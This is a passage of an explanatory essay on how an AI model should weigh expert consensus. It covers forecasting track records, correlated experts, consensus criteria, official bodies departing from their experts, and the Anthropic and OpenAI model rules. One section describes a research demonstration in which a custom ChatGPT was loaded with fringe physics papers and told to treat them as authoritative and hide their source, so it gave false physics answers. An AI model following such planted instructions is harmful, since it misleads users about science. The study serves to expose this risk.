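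So an assistant should apply the October consensus's ratio of 27 only if it starts from the base rate. If it has read the same data and already puts the risk of recession at 70%, multiplying by 27 would take it to about 98%, mostly by counting the data twice. In that case, the forecasters' opinion should move the assistant only to the extent that they interpret the data better than it does.

The reason the April forecasts were so poor is less clear. An and colleagues suggest that data may arrive late, that economic models may be bad at predicting unusual years, or that recessions may follow events nobody can foresee. They tested one version of the last idea by leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, and the forecasts were about as bad. Forecasters also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. This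 suggests a general problem with predicting unusual years, which an assistant that learned its economics from the same models might share.

### Thin, outdated and missing records

Many claims, such as climate forecasts for 2100, have hardly any record. Even when experts are deliberately tested, the results are unstable if there are few questions. In an ice sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated each expert's weight using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all of the weight in some recalculations and none in others. The researchers conclude that their tests support the method but not any particular set of weights.

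An assistant can get a longer record by including less similar cases. In Zheng and Zhang's results, with five test questions per subject, weighting models by their overall record gave 86.5% accuracy and weighting them by their record in each subject gave 85.9%. With fifty questions per subject, weighting by subject was more accurate, at 87.4% against 86.8%. A short record in exactly the right subject can therefore be worse than a long one that is roughly relevant, though it is hard to decide how dissimilar the added cases can be.

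Counting cases can also make a record look longer than it is. Many countries went into recession together in 2009, so missing those recessions was closer to one large mistake than to dozens of separate ones.

A second objection is that past performance may not continue. An and colleagues split the recessions into 70 before the Great Recession (the global downturn of the late 2000s) and 83 from then on. Forecasts made in April of the year before a recession hardly improved, missing all 70 of the earlier recessions and 78 of the 83 later ones. But forecasts made in April of the recession year missed 45 of the 70 and only 24 of the 83. Their success rate rose from 36% to 71%, so an assistant using the old record would have trusted the later forecasts too little.

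Giving recent cases more weight helps account for changes in a field, but it leaves a shorter record to judge by. It still can't reveal a change that has only just happened, such as a new forecasting method. But someone who defers equally to every field has the same problem, because they are also assuming that experts will be reliable in future, with less evidence about how reliable.

The objection about fairness is more awkward, because weighting by record could reward vagueness. Economists publish growth forecasts every year, and anyone can count their misses. A field whose experts only said things like "diet plays an important role in health" would have no misses to count, so an assistant might leave it at full weight while marking down the economists.

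Shrinkage partly fixes this, because a field with no record doesn't get a perfect score. It gets 50% under the uniform prior, while a field that was right 70 times out of 100 gets 71/102, or about 70%. But 50% is far too low for anatomists, who make few forecasts but are rarely wrong about where organs are. A better default is the success rate of comparable fields, if people can agree on which fields are comparable.

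Scoring experts could also change how they behave. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lose more reputation by being wrong than they gain by being right. If so, counting their yes-or-no errors could make them even more reluctant to predict a recession. Scoring their probabilities instead gives them a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting zero, and lower scores are better.

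An assistant should weight economists' forecasts by their record even if, as economists could argue, recessions are harder to predict than most things other fields study. That difficulty would be a good reason not to think less of economists, but it wouldn't make their forecasts more informative. For someone deciding in April whether to take a construction job that starts in January, a forecast of growth is equally uninformative whether the forecasters are bad at their work or the task is impossible.

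## The case for judging a consensus by how it was formed

On the third view of deference, an assistant can learn a lot from how the experts came to agree, even when a claim has no track record to check. Their agreement is good evidence if they used different methods and were free to disagree. But if they all took the claim from one influential paper, their agreement adds little to the evidence in that paper.

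Supporters of this view think that how a consensus was formed matters even in fields with a track record. Suppose nutrition researchers agree on two claims. Trials, animal experiments and population studies all support the first, while the second rests on questionnaires about what people remember eating. The field's track record is the same for both, but the first claim deserves more trust.

### What a hundred experts are worth

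Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors carries only as much information as a smaller set of independent ones. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity equally well, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average from this many independent experts:

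n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives the number of independent experts whose average would be as imprecise as the average of *n* correlated experts. It comes from comparing the error variances of the two averages. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between experts' errors adds a term for every pair of experts, which raises the variance to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

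With a correlation of 0.2, 100 experts count as about 4.8 independent ones. A thousand count as 4.98, and adding more never brings the total above 5, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. With a correlation of 0.05, 20 experts count as about 10. An assistant therefore learns less from hearing that thousands of scientists agree than from hearing that a few groups with little in common do.

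Here ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Experts also agree when they are all correct, so researchers can't work out ρ from agreement alone. They can estimate it from test questions with known answers, like the ones Cooke used, but for an open question 0.2 is a guess. Guessing 0.1 instead would double the limit to 10.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

Goldman had warned that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, and he wanted experts to have reached their views at least partly independently. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thought this was too simple, because researchers who criticise each other's work and divide the labour often do better than isolated individuals. He proposed asking whether the agreement is best explained by knowledge, luck, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front. He cited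 a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences in which geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels of radiation. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

- *Social calibration:* everyone who agrees is committed to the same standards of evidence, the same formalism (such as a set of equations) and the same basic scheme of what exists.
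- *Apparent consilience of evidence:* the agreement rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to point the same way.
- *Social diversity:* the people who agree are socially diverse.

Social calibration rules out agreement on words that people understand differently. Nutrition researchers who all accept that "diet plays an important role in health" might lack it. Miller asks only for *apparent* consilience because there is no accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence, and the available ones can give different answers.

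To show why he also requires diversity, Miller imagined a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and laboratory work suggests that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. Then tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

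A varied group can still agree on a wrong answer when separate influences all favour it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Miller pointed out that a prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were to blame. Physiologists also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from continuous treatment than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make his case, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

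Other philosophers explain the ulcer mistake differently. Miller noted that one blames the weakness of the bacterial theory before the 1980s, and another blames extreme views combined with results that spread too quickly. If scholars still disagree about why an old consensus went wrong, an assistant will find it hard to work out what, if anything, is wrong with a current one.

Miller's conditions are matters of degree, and he gave no way of turning them into a probability. He also stressed that a claim can be true and well supported even if the consensus on it doesn't meet the conditions. In that case the agreement adds nothing to the evidence, so the assistant would have to look at the evidence itself.

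### Criteria that a layperson could check

Oreskes (2019), in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an excerpt from her book *Why Trust Science?*, based trust in science on its sustained engagement with the world and its social character, meaning practices such as peer review that keep any one person's biases from controlling the result. Kuykendall (2022), in *Naomi Oreskes, Why trust science?*, lists the themes Oreskes drew from past failures as consensus, method, evidence, values and humility. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, Oreskes listed diversity instead of humility. These are things to look for, and she set no threshold for any of them.

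The failures Oreskes examined included eugenics and American geologists' rejection of continental drift. Kuykendall reports that all five of her cases had warning signs at the time. For example, the "limited energy" theory, which opponents of higher education for women relied on, was supported by a study of only seven women. Oreskes also found that when scientists had seemed to agree on something false, there had usually been informed dissent, so there was no real consensus. This defence needs some limit on how much dissent a consensus can include. Miller thought there was a consensus that HIV causes AIDS despite a few dissenting scientists. A stricter standard would leave almost nothing for an assistant to defer to.

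Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, did set a threshold. He wanted to identify claims that will last as long as science does, without having to analyse the studies behind them. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he stated two criteria:

- At least 95% of the scientists in the field would assert the claim "unambiguously and without caveats or hedging", and would call it an established scientific fact if asked.
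- The relevant scientific community is large, international and includes a substantial diversity of perspectives.

Vickers says that no claim meeting both criteria has ever been overturned. Some of these claims have since been tested directly. For example, scientists agreed that continents drift before they had instruments that could measure the movement, and later measurements confirmed it.

This is still a track record, but with a different reference class. Vickers counts past claims that had this kind of agreement behind them, rather than past claims in climate science or medicine. A perfect record is more reassuring the longer it is. Under the uniform prior used earlier, 10 successes out of 10 would give the next claim a 92% chance of surviving, and 50 out of 50 would give it 98%.

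The record may also look better than it is. Branch (2024), in *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, objects that Vickers never defines a diversity of perspectives. Vickers excludes nineteenth-century physics, an apparent example of an overturned consensus, because about 99% of the physicists were men. He admits that this may look like an easy way out. Branch agrees that it does, since Vickers hasn't shown that a mostly male field must lack diverse perspectives. If counterexamples can be excluded this way, the lack of remaining ones is less impressive.

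Even 95% agreement is hard to measure. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a survey in which only 78% of scientists in Argentina agreed that a virus causes Covid-19. A follow-up asked 577 scientists there a reworded question, and all but one of the 143 who replied agreed. Agreement in the first survey may have been lower because the invitation came from a philosopher and some scientists thought they were being tested on philosophical subtleties. An assistant applying the 95% threshold to that survey would have concluded that the cause of Covid was open to doubt.

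Vickers's criteria are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so a claim that fails them may still be true. Vickers says human-caused warming meets them. A forecast of next year's GDP clearly doesn't, and neither does most dietary advice, so the criteria don't settle many of the questions people ask an assistant.

### Agreement that is too good to be true

More agreement is not always better evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a Roman pot equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so it makes sense to repeat it. But in 1% of pots, half of them British, the maker added something that makes the test come back positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot is from.

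The chance that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row and falls to about 62% after 20. An ordinary British pot should have failed about six of those 20 tests, so the contamination, though unlikely at first, has become the more probable explanation.

Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled witnesses picking a suspect out of a police line-up. If one line-up in 10,000 is badly biased against the suspect, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant was acquitted if the judges condemned him unanimously.

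Long runs of agreement push the pot's chance of being British back towards its starting value of 50%, but not below. Suspicious unanimity is therefore a reason to ignore the agreement, but not to believe the opposite. The exception is when shared errors are more common for false claims. If only 20% of the contaminated pots were British, the probability would fall towards 20%. Miller's tobacco companies would create this problem, because they did not need to pay for agreement on truths that already suited them.

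In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén (2021) applied similar reasoning to experts. He asked whether a layperson should be more confident in a theory when all the experts accept it or when a few dissent. In his example, the layperson already knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept the theory. There is a 1% chance of *groupthink*, in which nearly all the other 49 copied the majority. Otherwise, each of the 49 forms an independent judgment, which is right 90% of the time.

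Without groupthink, all 49 would accept a true theory only about 0.6% of the time, but exactly 44 would accept it, for a total of 95, about 18% of the time. If groupthink produced agreement among all 100 half the time and among exactly 95 only 1% of the time (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio would be about 2 for unanimity and about 1,800 for 95 experts. Dellsén's own figures for groupthink also made 95 the strongest result, with 100 about as convincing as 86.

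He concluded that the roughly 97% agreement on human-caused warming is plausibly better evidence than 100% would have been. An assistant could tell a sceptical user that the few dissenters are a sign that climate scientists can disagree, and that most still agree humans are causing warming.

The argument has limits, which Dellsén mostly acknowledged. It doesn't apply where experts are very unlikely to be wrong, as with the shape of the Earth, because independent experts would be unanimous anyway. It also depends on why the dissenters dissent. If an oil company paid three scientists to reject a theory, their objections would show nothing about whether the other 97 had thought for themselves.

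### Predicting errors from incentives

*Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that outsiders can sometimes predict where experts will be wrong by looking at what the experts are rewarded for. Yudkowsky expects mistakes where decision-makers don't benefit from getting it right, where people who know better can't prove it to them, and where a system is broken in several places, so that nobody can fix it alone.

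Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan, which he thought had done enormous damage to the economy by keeping money too tight for years. Its governors would not have become richer by getting the policy right, and an outsider who spotted the mistake had no good way to profit by correcting it. Yudkowsky sided with economists who were already criticising the bank rather than working out the monetary theory himself, and he took Japan's growth after the bank changed course as evidence for their view.

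But anyone can tell a story about bad incentives in any field. Climate scientists need grants, doctors are paid for procedures, and economists want governments to invite them back. Suppose an outsider could find bad incentives behind 90% of mistaken consensuses and 80% of correct ones. Finding them would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so it would raise the chance that the experts are wrong from, say, 10% to about 11%.

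Yudkowsky knew that people could abuse the method, and advised them to test their skill at it with bets and experiments. He thought a person might improve on civilisation's best knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work, but that picking a side in an existing expert dispute could be worthwhile far more often. That is modest advice for an individual, but an assistant answers questions on thousands of subjects and could produce a plausible story about incentives for each.

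Incentives are much better evidence when someone has measured their effect. The study Goldman cited compared cancer drug research funded by companies with research funded by nonprofits. It gives an assistant a reason to discount the company-funded conclusions in particular, whereas a general suspicion that researchers are motivated by money would apply equally to both groups.

### When an official body leaves the experts

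Official bodies usually report what most researchers think, so reading their statements is a convenient way to learn the expert consensus. This method has recently failed in the United States.

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The CDC had previously stated there that vaccines do not cause autism. It now called this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, with an asterisk, and said this was because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the New York Times that he had ordered the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics rejected it.

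No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so the CDC's new standard would undermine any finding that a treatment is safe. The change also came from a politician's order rather than from researchers changing their minds. An assistant that treated the CDC's position as the expert consensus would have changed its answer anyway. Checking how the new position was formed would have given it good reason to keep its answer and tell users that the CDC now disagreed.

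The US government's January 2026 dietary guidelines are a harder case. An advisory committee of 20 researchers had recommended more beans, peas and lentils, less red and processed meat, and low-fat or fat-free dairy. The guidelines put more emphasis on protein, including from red meat, and recommended full-fat dairy. They drew partly on separate scientific reviews that the government had commissioned. They kept the existing advice to get no more than 10% of calories from saturated fat.

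The experts' position is less secure here, since 20 committee members aren't the whole field and much dietary advice rests on weaker evidence than vaccine safety does. Guidelines also involve judgements about cost, taste and what people will do. Kuykendall describes a reply to Oreskes by Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch, who point out that agreement on the science doesn't produce agreement on policy. So a government can reasonably depart from its advisers on what to recommend, but that doesn't give it authority on how saturated fat affects the heart.

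If a user asks whether to switch to whole milk, the assistant should say that the committee and the government disagree. It can also give figures that are useful whichever side the user trusts. On 2,000 calories a day, the 10% limit allows about 22 grams of saturated fat, and three cups of whole milk contain about 14.

Anthropic's rules for its model Claude allow it to disagree with official bodies when the evidence supports a different conclusion. But a model still needs to know what experts think if it is to follow those experts instead.

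### Reading a consensus out of the literature

One way to find out is to have a language model read the field's papers. Cheng, He and colleagues tried this in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) on high-temperature superconductivity, where physicists have argued for decades about why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. The team started with 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited 10% from each year. A model then scored each remaining paper from 0 to 5 for its support of each of nine possible mechanisms. It found some support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

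No single mechanism won, and support varied with the material and shifted as physicists discovered new materials. This fits what specialists already believed about the field. Cheng and colleagues also checked 50 papers using reworded instructions and different models. The overall pattern of scores stayed similar, and the largest differences were between models. This suggests that the method is fairly consistent, but several models can misread a paper in the same way, just as several experts can.

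Cheng and colleagues then multiplied each paper's score by its number of citations and by a factor that favoured newer research techniques. A technique introduced in 2006 counted about seven times as much as one from 1966. This moved support towards different mechanisms in several families of materials, even though the papers and the model's reading of them were the same.

In pure elements, for example, support moved away from the conventional explanation, in which atomic vibrations bind electrons into pairs. Cheng and colleagues suggest the weighting may reveal emerging reinterpretations. It seems at least as likely that physicists rarely use their newest techniques to defend an explanation they consider settled. In that case, an assistant relying on the weighted result could mistake a lack of recent interest for doubt.

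Citations are also an odd way to measure agreement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that criticise it. Weighting by citations can also give the most influence to the source of a shared error, because the paper everyone cites may be the one everyone copied. In the 1970s, this method might well have given extra weight to the paper that had seemed to refute the bacterial theory of ulcers.

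## The case for judging the evidence directly, and the case for giving no verdict

An assistant in the 1970s could have read the paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory of ulcers and checked whether the refutation worked, instead of counting the paper's citations. The fourth view of deference is that an assistant should do this with any question it can assess, and tell the user when its estimate differs from the experts'. The fifth view is that it should report what people believe and why, and leave the conclusion to the user. Anthropic's rules for its models lean towards the fourth view and OpenAI's towards the fifth, though neither company follows its view completely.

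### An assistant with its own estimate

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude. They want Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and they want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They consider it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy, and call this epistemic cowardice.

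If Claude judges the evidence directly, it still has to take expert agreement into account to make a calibrated estimate, because that agreement is evidence. But it also reads the studies, and may find something in them that the experts' agreement doesn't reflect.

Judging the evidence directly is easiest to defend when the evidence is new. A heart guideline written in 2023 can't reflect a trial published in November 2026, so an assistant that has read the trial knows something the committee didn't. But Elga's deferential assistant could handle this too, by asking what the committee would say after reading the trial. The two views differ only when the assistant has read the same studies as the experts and concludes that the experts misread them.

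Huemer's arithmetic about outsiders favours the assistant's own judgement if the assistant is more accurate than the experts. Suppose the experts get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the assistant gets 90, with unrelated errors. They disagree on about 26 questions, and the assistant is right on 18 of those, so it would get ten fewer questions right if it always followed the experts. If the assistant gets only 70 right, they disagree on 38 and it is right on 14. The case for direct judgement therefore depends on how accurate the assistant is on that kind of question. An assistant that learned from the experts' own writing will also share some of their errors, which it won't notice by consulting its own opinion.

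Askell and colleagues are much more cautious about what Claude does than about what it says. They point out that Claude often lacks context, can't always verify claims or consult colleagues, and can repeat an error across many conversations. Someone may also be deliberately deceiving it, and a series of plausible steps can lead it to a harmful conclusion. So they want Claude to stick closely to conventional behaviour when it acts, for instance if it finds evidence of fraud during a task. Most of these reasons seem to apply just as well to telling thousands of patients that their cardiologists are wrong.

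### AI systems as authorities

Even if an assistant is right to trust its own estimate, its users may not be right to trust it. The philosopher Benjamin Lange considers the users' position in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He thinks some AI systems may qualify as *artificial epistemic authorities*, which are far better placed than their users to reach the truth in some domain and can help them reach it. If so, users might treat these systems as Zagzebski wanted people to treat human authorities, letting the systems' output replace their own reasons because it is more accurate.

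Lange rejects replacement because he thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for AI. A system with impressive statistics can seem infallible, so people assume it has already considered whatever they know. It doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt, which makes its failures harder to spot. If it returns only a verdict, people who give up their own reasons get no others in their place. This last objection applies more to a program that reads X-rays than to a chat assistant, which can explain its answers at length, although its explanations may not match how it reached them.

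Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system that has proved reliable, but to withhold or reconsider that deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

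An assistant that contradicts nutrition researchers will usually meet the third condition, because the researchers are the disagreeing authority. It probably meets the first as well, since nobody has validated assistants on the effects of following a diet for thirty years. Under Lange's rule, then, an assistant may reach its own view of saturated fat, but a user has little reason to accept that view without hearing the argument. Lange thought few existing systems would qualify as authorities. His closest examples were narrow systems, such as medical imaging programs that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results.

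### Right answers and confident guesses

An assistant that always sided with experts would sometimes give up a correct answer. If it disagreed with a physicist about a calculation, for example, it would adopt the physicist's answer even if a line-by-line check had found a mistake in the physicist's work.

But an assistant that relies on its own judgment can mislead people by guessing. In an invented example, a model is asked 100 factual questions. It answers 60 correctly, guesses wrongly on 24, and declines to answer the other 16. About 29% of the answers it gives (24 of 84) are wrong.

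A model that knew just as much but guessed on only 5% of the questions it couldn't answer would give 2 wrong answers out of 62, or about 3%. An assistant that overrules experts therefore needs to recognise the limits of its knowledge, however much it knows. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, but they also warn that its behaviour might not always match their ideals.

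### From physics to nutrition

It is unclear how far a model's skill at physics calculations carries over to judging claims about diets or recessions. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of how it writes the rules for its models, that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in areas with objective success criteria, such as maths, but doesn't settle trade-offs between values. Nutrition and macroeconomics fall somewhere in between. Whether eating less red meat would lengthen people's lives is a matter of fact, but there is no established answer to check a model's judgement against.

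A well-posed physics problem contains the information needed to solve it, so better reasoning leads to better answers. In nutrition, the data are often inadequate. If people who eat little red meat also smoke less and exercise more, and the studies measured smoking and exercise badly, even a brilliant AI assistant can't use those studies to work out how red meat affects health. At best, it can be unsure to the right degree. That would still be better than an overconfident consensus, but it justifies lower confidence rather than claiming the opposite of what the experts say.

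Training is another difficulty. A company can reward a model for correct answers to maths problems, but it can't reward correct answers about the effects of a thirty-year diet until someone discovers those effects. Until then, the obvious substitute is to reward answers that match expert opinion. A model trained this way may become very good at predicting what experts will say, and its agreement with them would then provide almost no further evidence that they are right.

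Economic outcomes arrive slowly. In the data from An and colleagues, output fell in 11.7% of country-years, so a test on a single country would include about one recession a decade. All 63 countries would supply about seven a year on average, but many would share a cause. Testing a model on past recessions doesn't help much if its training data describes them, since it could do well just by recalling that 2009 was a bad year.

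Some of the skill probably carries over, because every dispute has parts that can be checked. An assistant can notice that a guideline misquotes a trial, or that a 20% relative increase in risk has become 20 percentage points in a summary. It can show the user both passages, so the user doesn't have to take its word for it. Direct judgement would be most defensible if the assistant were bold about steps like these and more modest about the overall conclusion.

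Researchers could also test how far the skill extends by asking models to predict the results of diet trials before publication. If a model got 20 of 25 right, the formula for short records would give it a 78% chance of being right about the next similar trial. Researchers would need to compare the model's record with that of a simple rule, because if most diet trials find no effect, always predicting no effect might do nearly as well.

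### Who chooses the papers

An assistant's judgement also depends on what it reads, which other people can control. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the danger in *Large language models eroding science understanding* with two physics topics, gravitational waves and the fine structure constant (a number that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from theory). They coined the word *malignment* for putting misleading material into a model's answers with the methods used to keep objectionable material out.

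For each topic, physicists picked ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics. They uploaded the papers to a custom version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-5.1. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to the archive. They didn't retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the rest took a few more hours.

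Two experts then marked the full answers out of ten for correctness. On the first four questions about the fine structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the altered version scored only zeros and ones. One question was whether the constant can be derived from the best way of packing objects. The experts answered that any match is a coincidence. Ordinary ChatGPT answered that there was no theoretical basis for a link, while the altered version answered yes and described several packing models.

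This shows that somebody can easily make a model misrepresent physics. It doesn't show that a model trying to judge honestly would believe the viXra papers, because the altered version was instructed not to check them. Deferring to experts wouldn't protect against such instructions either, since the instructions could just as easily have described the ten papers as the consensus. But a user can use a textbook to check what physicists believe. If an assistant gives only its own assessment, the user has nothing to check it against, so reporting the experts' view as well is safer.

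A smaller exercise by Collins and colleagues came closer to testing judgement. They asked several unaltered models to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. The discovery was of a neutron star with ten times the mass of the sun circling a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO couldn't have detected a system with such a heavy black hole. Only one or two models noticed the first problem, and none noticed the second.

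The prompt asked for a write-up, not a critique, and newer models may do better. But users often give an assistant false premises without asking it to check them. Collins and colleagues argue that scientists learn what not to read by spending years among other scientists, which language models haven't done.

### Leaving the conclusion to the user

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models never to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether through outright manipulation, selective emphasis or refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI bases its rules on the view that freely forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and it wants an assistant to help humanity without shaping it.

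One argument for giving no verdict is that an assistant can overstep even when it is right, because it would be nudging hundreds of millions of people towards one opinion. When it is wrong, users who see only its verdict have little chance of noticing. Users who know which researchers believe what, and why, can at least see where the argument might fail.

But OpenAI's neutrality mostly concerns values. If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". If they ask whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and opinions without taking a side. Some moral questions are exceptions, and the model should say plainly that genocide is wrong. If a user asked about processed meat, the model would therefore say that it causes cancer but let them decide whether eating it is worth the risk.

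These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. The December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In March 2026, OpenAI still described objectivity as a default that users and developers could override only with explicit instructions.

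So a company could use the model in an app that argues for a single diet, and the app's users might not know it had been instructed to do so. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where the model should not let other people's customisation introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Collins and colleagues built their altered versions inside ChatGPT, so they appear to have got past this rule.

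In July 2025, President Trump used similar language in an order telling federal agencies to buy language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, a summary in a database of AI policy, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. The order itself, The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to federal purchasing and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

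The White House budget director issued the guidance in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The Washington Examiner reported that companies seeking government contracts would have to measure and disclose political bias in their models (*OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*). Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets those companies evaluate themselves.

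Measuring a model's bias on a factual question is hard without first deciding what the facts are. An evaluator who took the CDC's rewritten web page as neutral would rate the answer "vaccines don't cause autism" as biased, while one who went by the research would rate it as accurate. Here, a model can be both truthful and neutral only if the evaluator bases the definition of neutral on the evidence.

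### False balance and proportion

The usual complaint about assistants that give no verdict is that they create false balance. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum post about the first version of the spec, says that institutions that don't want to look biased often give vague both-sides answers, and that such answers are inadequate when the stakes are high. The post recommends that the assistant separate factual claims from value judgements by stating the facts and then saying what follows from them for someone with particular values.

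OpenAI says its models should give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", and should avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. If 97% of climate scientists accept that people are causing global warming, the dissenters would get about nine words of a 300-word answer.

But expert acceptance and evidential support can differ, so the assistant has to choose which one determines how much space each position gets. If it counts how many experts hold each position, it is following the consensus without saying so. If it goes by the strength of the evidence, it has judged the studies itself. Proportionate reporting therefore avoids false balance only by relying on one of the views it was supposed to replace. The assistant still reaches something close to a verdict, but expresses it through word counts, which users can't easily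 interpret.

OpenAI also wants models to present the strongest arguments for each position, which is hard to do in nine words. With more space, a good argument for a fringe position may persuade people who can't tell what is wrong with it. Stating the proportion would help, because "about 97 in 100 climate scientists agree" is clearer than giving the minority view a shorter paragraph. False balance would also break Anthropic's rules, in which Askell and colleagues forbid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

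### One question about saturated fat

Suppose a healthy user asks whether keeping saturated fat below 10% of calories will reduce their risk of a heart attack. Suppose also that 85% of nutrition researchers would say yes, while an assistant that has read the same trials puts the chance that the answer is yes at 60% (both figures are invented).

An assistant following Anthropic's rules should avoid sounding surer than it is. It might say that the limit probably helps, but that the trials are less convincing than the official advice suggests, and explain why. An assistant following OpenAI's rules would probably start with the majority view as the best supported, then briefly give the doubters' best argument. It would express any remaining uncertainty in words, because OpenAI tells its models not to use percentages for this unless asked. Both assistants should give a user who mentions loving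 butter the same facts they would give anyone else, and let that user decide whether to give it up.

The answers would differ more if the assistant's estimate were 30%. Under Anthropic's rules, it would then tell the user that it thinks most of the researchers are wrong. Under OpenAI's rules, the answer depends on how the assistant judges which position has the strongest scientific support. It would still say yes if it went by published expert opinion, but it would say much the same as Claude if it went by its own reading of the trials. OpenAI also forbids models from deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding, and the assistant's own doubts might well count as such information.

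The assistant could avoid most of this conflict by giving the two opinions separately. It could say that most nutrition researchers think the limit helps, then say that it is less sure from its own reading of the trials and give a reason the user can look up. The user would then know which opinion is the assistant's and could give it less weight, because the assistant has no track record on diets.

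## How accurate political experts, economists and climate scientists have been

Weighting each consensus by its field's track record makes sense only if those records differ. Some kinds of expert have been making predictions long enough for researchers to check them. The evidence partly supports the common assumption that climate scientists predict well and that economists and political experts predict badly, although researchers tested the fields in very different ways.

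### Political experts

The best-known study of expert forecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism predicted political and economic events, some in their own field and some outside it. According to jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them by likelihood. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Long Now, a foundation that summarised a talk by Tetlock, counts 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios counts more than 82,000. The larger count probably includes the three probabilities in each answer as separate forecasts.

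Tetlock's experts were 80% confident on average but right less than 40% of the time, according to the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning. Someone picking one of three outcomes at random would be right a third of the time. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. More sophisticated statistical rules were much more accurate than the experts, according to the investment research firm CXO Advisory. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) quotes Tetlock's conclusion that, beyond a bare minimum, knowing a subject "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence".

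In the experts' defence, jasoncollins.blog's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* points out that all the outcomes on offer were plausible, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. They were also filling in a survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for uninformed people, did very badly. So a user who knows nothing about a country's politics would do better to trust an expert than to guess, but might do better still by assuming that things will stay as they are.

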